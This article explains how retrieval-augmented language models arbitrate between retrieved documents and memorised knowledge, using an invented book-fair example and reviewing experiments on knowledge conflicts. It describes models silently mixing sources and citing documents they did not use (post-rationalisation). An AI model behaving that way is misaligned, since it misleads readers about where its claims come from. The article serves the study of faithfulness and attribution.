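# How language models combine retrieved documents with memorised knowledge when the two disagree

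## Two sources of knowledge and the ways an answer can use them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Chatbots and AI search assistants run on such models, and many of them fetch documents before they answer. Their answers can then draw on both the documents and what the model memorised during training. Often the two sources agree, or one fills a gap in the other. When they disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, the answer may follow either one, report both, or mix statements from each without telling the reader. According to the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the idea gained attention in 2021, when Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and checked which version question-answering systems repeated.

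### How documents and memory reach the answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. If $q$ is the question, $d$ the documents and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

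$$P(y \mid d, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid d, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what the model learned in training and can state without $d$. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) locates this knowledge in the weights, which makes it expensive to correct because a full update requires retraining. Facts can't be looked up directly in the weights, so researchers usually test a model's memory by asking it a question without supplying any document and recording the closed-book answer.

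Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of filling in $d$. A search step finds passages related to the question in a collection of texts, and the software places the best matches in the model's input beside the question. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens, fetched 30 chunks per question with a keyword search, re-ranked them, and gave the model the top five. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), as does much of the motivation, which is that people can inspect the retrieved texts and swap the collection for a newer one as the world changes. Swapping the collection leaves the model's weights unchanged, which guarantees some disagreement between the two sources.

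In this formula, documents and memory both affect the probability of the next token, and no token is labelled with its source. Every token already in the answer also becomes input for the next. The document can therefore determine the date in one sentence while memory determines a related date in the following sentence.

Suppose the website of an invented event, the Eskermouth Book Fair, announced for months that the fair would open on 14 June and that stall applications would close four weeks earlier, on 17 May. A model memorised this in training. In late May the organisers postponed the fair but kept the four-week rule, so the deadline is now 23 August. On 1 June a bookseller asks an assistant built on the model when the fair opens and when stall applications close. The search step returns the organisers' notice, which gives only the fair's dates, 20 to 28 September.

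### Three types of conflict

Xu and colleagues distinguish three types of knowledge conflict by where the contradiction occurs. In a context-memory conflict, the text in the model's input (the context) contradicts its memory, as when the notice gives 20 September but the model memorised 14 June. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as they would if the search step returned both the notice and the old web page. In an intra-memory conflict, the memory itself is inconsistent. The model might answer 14 June when asked "When does the Eskermouth fair open?" but May when asked "In which month is the Eskermouth fair?" *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, still uses this scheme to classify its conflicts.

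The types can occur together, and intra-memory conflict in particular complicates the other two. If the model answers June to one wording of the question and May to another, it has no single remembered date for the notice to contradict. Claims about what the model remembers are safest when its closed-book answer stays the same however the question is worded.

Xu and colleagues identify two main causes of context-memory conflict. One is that the world has changed since training, in which case the newer document is right. The other is misinformation, where someone has planted a false text or the search step has retrieved a careless one, and memory may be the better source. A conflict alone is therefore no evidence of which source is wrong. If a prankster had posted the Eskermouth notice, the model would receive exactly the same words, but 14 June would be correct.

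An opening date is what Augenstein calls a temporal fact, one that changes over time. Static facts have a single version, and disputable facts depend on the viewpoint. Augenstein also reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in documents returned by a search, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. The problem may therefore be smaller than those tests suggest, but this is an average, and a bookseller asking about a postponed fair is more likely than most to encounter a conflict.

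### Four relations between a document and memory

Conflict is one of four relations between a document and a model's memory listed in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024). A supportive document repeats what the model has already memorised, as the old web page with the 14 June date would. A complementary document supplies part of what the answer needs, and memory supplies the rest. The paper's example is a question about the shape of the planet where Z-man, a made-up character, was born. The document gives the birthplace as Earth, and the model has to supply the fact that the Earth is spherical. A conflicting document contradicts what the model has memorised about the point in question. An irrelevant document has no bearing on the question, like a page about parking in Eskermouth.

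How a document relates to memory depends on the question, so one document can relate to it in several ways. The notice conflicts with memory on the opening date. On the stall deadline it complements memory, because working out the date of 23 August requires both the new opening date from the notice and the four-week rule from memory. The best answer to the bookseller therefore draws on both sources, and people often want these systems to use memory alongside a document. The answer goes wrong when it also carries over something the document has made obsolete, such as 17 May.

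### Five things the answer can do

Arbitration is the process, designed or not, that determines whether the output draws on one source, the other or both. For the bookseller's question, it has five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the bookseller reads |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the document | The fair opens on 20 September. The notice gives no deadline for stalls. |
| Hold to memory | The fair opens on 14 June. Stall applications closed on 17 May. |
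| Report both and flag the disagreement | The organisers' notice has 20 September. Older information had 14 June, with a stall deadline of 17 May. Check with the organisers. |
| Give neither | The opening date is unclear. |
| Mix the two | The fair opens on 20 September. Stall applications closed on 17 May. |

Reporting both answers seems cautious, and some researchers treat it as the right choice. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) expects a model to do this in its RAG setting, but to answer from the passage alone or from memory alone in other tasks. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models rarely give one answer per source unprompted. Other experiments found both answers represented inside the model when the output stated only one, so a model that gives one answer may still have represented the other.

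A model can decline to answer even when the document and its memorised knowledge would together suffice. Cheng and colleagues gave models biology questions that required both sources and included an "unknown" option, after checking that each model remembered the fact it would need. Several models chose "unknown" more often when they had a document with the missing information, and an instruction to combine it with their own knowledge, than when they had no document. The rate rose from 36% to 60% for OpenAI's GPT-4o but fell from 66% to 46% for OpenAI's o1.

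The last row of the table is a mixed answer, in which some claims come from the context and others from memory. Unlike the others, it is hard to notice. An answer that holds to memory gives a wrong date, which anyone with the notice can catch. In the mixed answer, the opening date is right, the deadline is wrong but sounds plausible for a September fair, and the two sentences do not contradict each other. The bookseller concludes that it is too late and gives up, although nearly twelve weeks remain.

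Mixing the two sources can be harmless if the answer makes clear which information comes from which. It could give 20 September from the notice, add that applications have usually closed four weeks before the opening, work out a deadline of 23 August, and mention that the notice has nothing on stalls. Silent mixing omits these labels, and can mislead even when the resulting sentences are true. An answer that cited the notice for the 23 August deadline would give the correct date but falsely imply that the notice confirmed it.

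### True, supported, and produced by the document

To describe what went wrong in a mixed answer, we need to distinguish three properties of a claim that people usually treat as one when they call it "sourced".

A claim is true if it matches the world, and a passage supports it if the claim follows from the passage's text, whether or not the claim is true. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cites an intuitive test for support from earlier work by Rashkin and colleagues. A passage P supports a statement s if a person can properly assert "According to P, s". The third property, provenance, is the source that caused the model to write the claim. If that source is a document, changing the relevant words in it would tend to change the output. Worledge and colleagues draw much the same distinction between sources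 that corroborate an output and sources that contributed to it, although by contributing sources they mainly mean training data.

Here is the fair again, with one claim that has all three properties and three claims that have exactly one each.

| Claim in the answer | How it came about | True | Supported by the document | Produced by the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fair opens on 20 September. | The model followed the notice. | yes | yes | yes |
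| Stall applications close four weeks before the opening. | The model recalled the rule; the notice has nothing on it. | yes | no | no |
| The fair opens on 14 June. | The model recalled the date, and the search step happened to return the old web page instead of the notice. | no | yes | no |
| The fair opens on 28 September. | The model took the closing date in the notice for the opening date. | no | no | yes |

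The claim about 14 June would pass an entailment check, which is an automatic test of whether a claim follows from a passage, and a reader who followed the citation would find the date on the page. But the date is outdated, and the model did not use the page to produce it. The 28 September claim fails the same check, although the model did use the notice. Whether a cited document supports a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether the model used that document.

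A cited document can also support a true claim without being the source of the model's answer. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for Germany's capital answers Berlin and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have recalled the answer from memory and then cited a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The difference is very hard to see because the output is the same either way. They count a citation as faithful only if the cited text is among the retrieved documents, supports the statement, and causally affected it, and they hold that an answer from memory should not cite a document.

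Whether a model took a claim from the passage or from memory seems to matter little for a single easy fact that the passage supports, since the reader can confirm it anyway. It seems to matter more when the reader cannot easily judge support. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as fields in which the documents are complex and a quick check may mislead. Knowing the source of an answer also helps predict the next one. A model that answered "Berlin" from memory might still answer "Berlin" when a later document names a different city.

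When a document and the model's memory agree, either could have produced the answer, so conflicts between them are useful for identifying the source. If the model's closed-book answer is reliably 14 June but it writes 20 September with the notice in its input, the date almost certainly came from the notice.

### Why silent mixing matters

Suppose the mixed answer to the bookseller ends with a single link to the organisers' notice. A reader will naturally take the link to support both sentences, but the notice supports only the opening date. Opening the link would reveal this, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to a survey reported by Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. Mismatches between citation and source are not rare. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*,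 found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

A real case from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is close to the Eskermouth one. For this study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded answers from four AI assistants. On 30 May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot who the pope was. Copilot replied that the current pope was Francis, and then that Francis had died on 21 April 2025, citing the same Dutch Wikipedia article for both statements. The journalists were grading accuracy and sourcing, and did not trace where each statement came from. The first may have come from memory and the second from the article, but the first could equally have come from an outdated copy of the article. An attentive reader would notice that the two statements conflict, a warning the bookseller would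 not have.

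## How experiments create a conflict and score the outcome

Copilot's answer about the pope can't be traced to its sources, because the journalists neither chose the article nor knew what the model remembered. A controlled experiment settles both in advance, usually in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a document and record the closed-book answer.
2. Build or find a document that gives a different answer.
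3. Ask again with the document in the model's input.
4. Compare the reply with the two known answers and label it.

For the Eskermouth fair, the closed-book answer is 14 June and the document's answer is 20 September. A reply of "20 September" gets the label "document", "14 June" gets "memory", and any other reply goes into a leftover category.

Experiments differ most in how they produce the conflicting document, which they do in four main ways. The results below come from models released up to 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but researchers still use the designs.

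### Swapping one name for another

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by editing existing passages. They started with questions paired with a passage containing the answer, and kept those whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. Software then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. In the main experiment, the replacement was a random answer of the same type from another question. For example, one question asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered Germany.

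The main model was T5, a Google language model that the researchers trained further on one of two question sets. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and NewsQA contains questions about news articles. When a name in the passage was swapped, the model trained on Natural Questions usually gave the new answer in no more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, compared with up to 75% for the model trained on NewsQA.

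In this experiment, Longpre and colleagues skipped the closed-book step. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the unedited passage, and treated the original answer as the memorised one. This is reasonable for questions the model saw in training. But the model may have answered a new question by reading the original passage, in which case it has no memorised answer for the edited passage to contradict.

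Swapping a name also leaves the surrounding text unchanged. Human graders found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Even a fluent sentence can contain clues to the original answer. If London replaces Washington, D.C. as the American capital, the passage may still say that the Washington Monument is in the capital. The original answer can also remain in parts of the input that the software did not edit, such as the passage's title.

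### The memorisation ratio

To express the outcome as one number, Longpre and colleagues defined a memorisation ratio. Let $p_o$ be the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ the share that give the substituted one. Then

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

The ratio ranges from 0, when the model never kept the original answer, to 1, when it never adopted the new one.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, list the earlier Natural Questions result as 17% original answers and 47% substituted ones. The ratio is $0.17 / (0.17 + 0.47) \approx 0.27$. It excludes the other 36% of replies, which gave neither answer, so a model that gave the original answer 27% of the time and the substituted one 73% of the time would get the same score.

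Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these leftover replies to same-type swaps. In nearly half, the model made up an answer. For example, when a passage was edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". In a fifth, the model gave one of the two expected answers in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and failed because the test required an exact match. A reply that gave both answers would also fail. The ratio therefore covers only replies that exactly match one of the two expected answers.

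Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that extends T5 to read up to 100 passages at once. They swapped the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The table gives some of their results on Natural Questions as percentages, with the earlier result in the top row. Each row covers a slightly different set of questions, because each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly before the swap.

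| Passages per question in training | Passages when answering | Original answer | Substituted answer | Any other reply | Memorisation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | 1 | 17 | 47 | 36 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

The models in the third and fourth rows have almost the same ratio, although one adopted the document's answer half the time and the other 71% of the time. We would conclude from the ratio alone that both simply followed the document.

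### Writing a fluent false document

A passage written from scratch needn't contain any clues to the old answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked each model for an answer from memory and some supporting background. They then chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One of these passages describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace, and cites the French government's website.

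Two checks removed weak examples. The first, an entailment check, confirmed that each passage supported its answer. In the second, the researchers gave the model its own background text as the document and dropped the question if the model changed its answer. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts such as who directed a film, between 2% and 17% of answers changed, depending on the model. The second check is useful because a model that changes its answer when shown its own supporting text probably had no firm memory of that answer.

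Xie and colleagues found that one reply could contain both the memorised and the rival answer, which made automatic scoring hard. They therefore offered the model three options: the memorised answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

When given passages with swapped names, the same models often gave their memorised answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. With the generated passages, they mostly adopted the rival answer. When the input contained two generated passages for the rival answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. The pattern was weaker on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, where the ratio was 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The models gave their memorised answers much more often when the input also supported them. With one passage for each answer, the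 PopQA ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4.

These percentages combine cases where the model was misled with cases where it was corrected. If the memorised answer was correct, the rival answer was false. If the memorised answer was wrong, the researchers used the true answer as the rival. ChatGPT's closed-book answers on PopQA were wrong about as often as they were right, so a low ratio could mean that the model accepted false answers, true corrections or both. The passages also differ from real web pages, which seldom devote a whole paragraph to arguing for the one fact someone asks about.

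### Using real documents that correct the model

People usually add retrieval to a model to fill gaps and correct errors. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) built their experiment around that use in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They first asked models questions from six existing datasets without the accompanying passages, and discarded every question the model answered correctly. They also discarded questions where the model's answer did not contradict the passage, for example because it was too broad. Then they asked the remaining questions again with the real, unedited passage. One model had answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the disease named in the passage was cholera.

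Each reply got one of three labels: a correct update, a retained memory, or an incorrect update, where the model changed its answer but was still wrong. Across three open models, including Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, the share of retained memories ranged from 0.1% to 6.2%, depending on the model and the question set. For Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, about 77% of replies were correct updates and about 21% were incorrect updates.

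The share of retained memories may be too low because a reply counted as retained only if it matched the closed-book answer exactly. If the model repeated the same wrong answer in new words, the reply counted as an incorrect update, a much larger category than retained memories.

Memorised answers also affected how the models used the passages. One question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its closed-book answer, Beyoncé. To test whether such mentions mattered, Kortukov and colleagues added the words "Unrelated text" after the passage, followed by the model's wrong answer. This raised the share of memorised answers that Llama 2 7B kept on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 12.5%.

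Real documents make the test more realistic, but it uses only questions that the model gets wrong closed-book. Many of those wrong answers are presumably guesses, and a guess should be easier to displace than a well-learned fact. The low rates may therefore be due as much to weak memories as to good documents. The design also assumes perfect retrieval, where the passage always contains the right answer, so it can't show how a model responds to a passage that gives a wrong answer.

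### Altering a value by degrees

A test needs both true and false documents, because a model that ignores every document gets a perfect score when all of them are false, and a model that copies everything does well when all of them are true. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes both kinds. Its 1,294 questions cover drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the questions from real pages, and the researchers gave models both the original text and versions with an altered answer.

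For three of the subjects, the researchers multiplied the correct number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. If a drug's maximum dose were 20 mg, the altered versions would give 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 30, 40, 60, 100 and 200 mg. They moved years by up to a century in either direction, and altered names in three increasingly drastic ways, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

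Researchers can then measure how often models adopt the document's value as two other quantities vary. One is the model's confidence in its closed-book answer, which Wu and colleagues computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of that answer. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and plotted the share of replies in each band that adopted the document's value. Models adopted it less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The slope of the fitted line ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, an increase in confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 goes with a drop of 4.5 percentage points in adoption. At −0.1, the drop is one point, so in some cases even a very confident model was only slightly less likely to adopt the document's value.

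The other quantity is the distance between the altered value and the truth. Models adopted the altered value less often as this distance grew, so if the true dose were 20 mg, a model would tend to adopt 24 mg more often than 200 mg. This gives some protection against absurd documents, but it is weakest against small errors, which a reader is also less likely to notice.

The evidence on distance is stronger than the evidence on confidence, because the researchers changed the value themselves while keeping the question the same, but only observed confidence. Questions that a model answers confidently may differ from others in many ways, such as how well known their subjects are, and any of these differences could also affect adoption.

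Testing in both directions also shows whether a model rejects wrong documents selectively or ignores documents in general. When only the memorised answer was correct, GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 60.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 31.3%. When only the document was correct, both followed it about 90% of the time, so Claude was not just ignoring documents. Wu and colleagues caution that their test contains far more errors than ordinary search results do, so these rates do not predict how often models go wrong in everyday use. The questions also ask for single facts and do not require combining several documents.

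### Why early papers reached opposite conclusions

Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory, while Xie and colleagues concluded that they readily accept a document that contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports that models kept to memory in about 47% of cases in Longpre's 2021 experiments and followed the document in about 96% of cases in Xie's later ones. The paper attributes the gap to the coherence of the documents, because swapping a name in a passage leaves clues that something is wrong, which a fluent passage lacks.

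The 96% figure fits ChatGPT's memorisation ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, a result for one model on one question set. The 47% figure does not match the original results, where models kept the memorised answer in up to 20% or 75% of cases, depending on the training set. It does match the share of replies that followed the document in the list by Chen and colleagues, so someone has probably reversed the figure. The comparable figures are 47% and 96% for following the document, or about 27% and 4% as memorisation ratios.

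That is still a large difference, but part of it comes from the scoring. In 2021 the models wrote their own answers, and 36% of these matched neither expected answer. ChatGPT later chose from three options, and when its input contained only rival passages, it picked "uncertain" for 0.2% of the PopQA questions. Multiple choice almost eliminates the unmatched answers that lowered the earlier share.

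The best evidence that coherence matters comes from Xie and colleagues, who compared swapped and generated passages on the same models. But the generated passages also contained more detail and more argument for their answer, so the comparison shows that the way a document is written matters a great deal, but not how much of the effect is due to coherence alone. Detail also had an effect in a separate test, where ChatGPT saw one passage for each answer. It chose the rival one 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% of the time when the researchers cut the rival passage down to the bare answer. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the 2026 experiments did not vary coherence either. In those experiments a single false sentence was usually enough to change a model's answer, which suggests that a document need not be elaborate if nothing else in the input contradicts it.

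Coherence also can't explain why Chen and colleagues got such low ratios with the same crude swaps. Training seems to be the better explanation. With one passage per question, the retrieved text contained the right answer only about half the time, which probably encouraged the model to learn to answer from memory. With 100 passages, the answer was there 89% of the time. Longpre and colleagues had already found that models trained on less relevant passages relied more on memory. Jeripity Venkata instead argues that 100 altered passages overwhelmed the model's memory, but the table above includes a model that trained with 100 passages per question and saw only one when it answered, and its ratio was just 1.5%.

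Coherence therefore seems to explain much of the change within one set of models and rather less of the gap between papers.

### What a single label leaves out

All four designs give each reply one label, which suits questions with short answers. Chen and colleagues note that answers of several sentences would need further work. Multiple choice rules out mixed answers, since the model has to pick one option.

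Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, criticise tests that record only which source the model followed. They gave five recent models questions from three test sets, including the one by Xie and colleagues, and asked for a justification of two to four sentences before the choice. Another model judged that only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. Two replies labelled "document" can therefore differ in whether they warn the reader that the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

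Scoring the warning separately recovers some of the lost information, but the test still assigns only one source per question. For example, researchers might ask when the Eskermouth fair opens, and the model might reply that it opens on 20 September and that stall applications closed on 17 May. The opening date comes from the document, but the deadline is an obsolete one the model memorised. Because the reply contains the September date, the test labels it "document" and counts it as a success, just as it would if the reply had left out the deadline. Asking about the deadline in a separate question would not reliably reveal the mixture, because the model might answer differently there than in a sentence that follows the new opening date. To detect the mixture, researchers have to label each claim within the same answer and know what the model has memorised about each one.

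## What makes a model follow the document or its memory

Labelling each answer as coming from either the document or memory can show what pushes a model towards one source, though it can't show when an answer mixes the two. Researchers vary one thing at a time, such as how famous the subject is or how the claim is worded in the document, and count how often the answer changes. Most of these experiments still use short questions and false documents.

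### Familiar subjects

The memorisation ratio gives one number for a whole test, so it can't show which documents were convincing or on which subjects the model gave way easily. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a measure for each. For a question $q$ about some person or place, let $p(a \mid c, q)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ with document $c$ in its input. Let $p(a \mid q)$ be the average of that probability over all the documents in the test. The persuasion score of the document is

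$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

It is zero if the document leaves every probability at its average, and it grows as the document pulls them away. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score over the documents:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q).$$

Suppose the search step is equally likely to return the Eskermouth notice or the old web page, and the model considers only two opening dates, June and September. It gives September a probability of 0.9 with the notice and 0.1 with the old page, so the average is 0.5. Each document has a persuasion score of $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$, and the question's susceptibility is also 0.37. If the answer always matched the document, the susceptibility would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the model gave June a probability of 0.9 with either document, the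 susceptibility would be zero.

The scores measure the size of a shift but not its direction, so a high score doesn't mean the model gave the document's answer. The researchers used Pythia, a family of small open models with public training text, and asked about 122 kinds of fact. Half the subjects were real and half were names GPT-4 invented. In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Subjects that appeared near the answer more often in the training text also tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The smallest Pythia model showed no difference between real and invented subjects, presumably because it had learned too little about the real ones.

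### Facts that change

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that memories of facts that have changed several times were hard to override in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. One might expect these memories to be easy to override, because the training data contains several versions of each fact.

One study used edits on Wikidata, a public database of facts, to judge whether a fact changes over time. Facts with no edits counted as static and facts with more than one as temporal. The study replaced the answer in real Wikipedia passages about these facts with a similar one and tested models on both versions. It took disputable facts from controversial Wikipedia articles where editors had reversed each other's wording. A model was "persuaded" if it gave a different answer without the document but switched to the document's answer after seeing it, and "stubborn"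 if it repeated its original answer even though the document contradicted it.

| Type of fact | Llama 2: persuaded / stubborn | Mistral: persuaded / stubborn | Qwen2: persuaded / stubborn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 78.4% / 6.2% | 70.5% / 5.4% | 61.5% / 6.9% |
| Temporal | 61.0% / 9.4% | 51.6% / 7.0% | 44.8% / 7.5% |
| Disputable | 63.8% / 9.4% | 62.5% / 6.5% | 59.5% / 7.4% |

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that competing versions of a fact in memory make a new one harder to establish. But while the share of Llama 2's replies that switched to the document's answer was 17 points lower for temporal facts than for static ones, the share that kept the memorised answer was only 3 points higher, so most of the lost replies must have given some other answer. The models' accuracy without a document was also only 7% to 13% on static and temporal facts, so the experiment provides little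 evidence about well-learned facts.

This may also explain why the spread of Llama 2's closed-book answers had no correlation with how far a document moved its answers on temporal facts. The researchers measured spread by sampling ten answers per question and grouping them by meaning. In ClashEval, by contrast, models adopted a document's value less often when they were confident in their own. The number of edits was a better predictor for Llama 2, with a correlation of −0.27, so more edits tended to go with smaller changes in its answers. This is a problem for retrieval because people need it most for facts that change, such as the opening date of a fair.

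### Popular facts and answers already given

Jeripity Venkata tested larger and newer models in May 2026, with 9,970 calls to five of them. The main experiment used 450 PopQA questions in three equal groups, sorted by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each document was a single sentence with a wrong answer of the right type, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The film's director was Gus Trikonis.)

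In one condition, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In another, the model received a conversation in which it had already given its closed-book answer, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", added the false sentence, and repeated the question. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, popular subjects |
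| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

With the document alone, popularity made little difference except for Llama, which followed the sentence for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of popular ones. Once the models had given their own answers, popular facts resisted more in four of the five. The effect in Gemini was too small to be reliable. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for popular facts, but in its results this is the rate for obscure ones.)

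Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that an earlier answer brings the memory into competition with the document. A weaker version of the test seems to support this. When a single message reminded the model of its answer ("You said...") and then gave the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time. But only the longer conversation included the words "New source disagrees". Pointing out the conflict might be enough to make the model more careful, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of having already answered.

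The scoring is also crude. Software searched each reply for the two expected names, ignoring matches shorter than six characters, so it could miss a short surname. It couldn't tell whether a reply adopted a name or mentioned it only to reject it, which is a likely response when the user has just pointed out a disagreement. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in the longer conversation matched neither name, so its low rate is partly due to hedging.

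Popularity probably matters because models memorise popular facts more reliably. Their closed-book accuracy on the 450 questions ranged from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5, so many of the memorised answers were wrong. With the one-message reminder, Llama followed the false sentence in 83.0% of cases when its closed-book answer was wrong and in 56.6% when it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

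The number of Wikidata edits, which predicted resistance in DYNAMICQA, had no effect here once popularity was taken into account. The two results are compatible because PopQA mostly asks about directors, authors and genres, which rarely change. Jeripity Venkata also counted every edit to the subject's entry, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. A politician's entry can have hundreds of edits, none of them to the fact of who their father is.

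### How the document makes its claim

Some of Llama's refusals in the document-alone condition were responses to very unlikely claims. One was that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another was that John Farrow, a film director who died decades before *Breaking Bad* began, directed the series. But most of the refusals were on questions that Llama had answered correctly closed-book, so implausibility was only part of the reason.

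The stated authority of a claim can matter as much as its content. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about the colours of things after reading false claims about them. It followed the claim in 90% of cases when the wording was authoritative ("The grass is definitely purple"), but in only 14% when the input called the claim an "unverified rumor". Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the rate by about one percentage point. The gap between "definitely" and "rumor" is partly due to the model reading the input correctly, since someone who reports an unverified rumour hasn't claimed that it is true.

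The same goes for some of the results in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 open models. A model counted as convinced only if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most convincing, along with formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with small children. Weak claims, reports of what someone else believes, and counterfactuals were among the least convincing. A counterfactual such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that keeps its answer has understood the sentence. The claims were also presented as statements from a user, and a model may treat a retrieved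 page differently.

Confident wording doesn't always make a model more likely to follow a document. In the Pythia experiments by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, adding "Definitely" made documents more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. They suggest that the word may simply make "Yes" a more likely next token.

Signs of authority seem less important in real documents, which vary in many ways at once. Augenstein reports that models made more use of pages from fact-checking sites, perhaps because these are direct and assertive, but that references to external sources had little relation to how much a model used a page. Models also favoured documents that resembled the question, and they were less faithful to long documents.

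Text written by a model has an advantage because it resembles the question. Some systems ask a model to write a background passage from memory and add it to the input with the retrieved passage. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied questions for which exactly one of these two passages led to the right answer. The passages were about the same length and appeared in random order. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered correctly in 91.3% of cases when the model-written passage led to the right answer, but in only 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage did.

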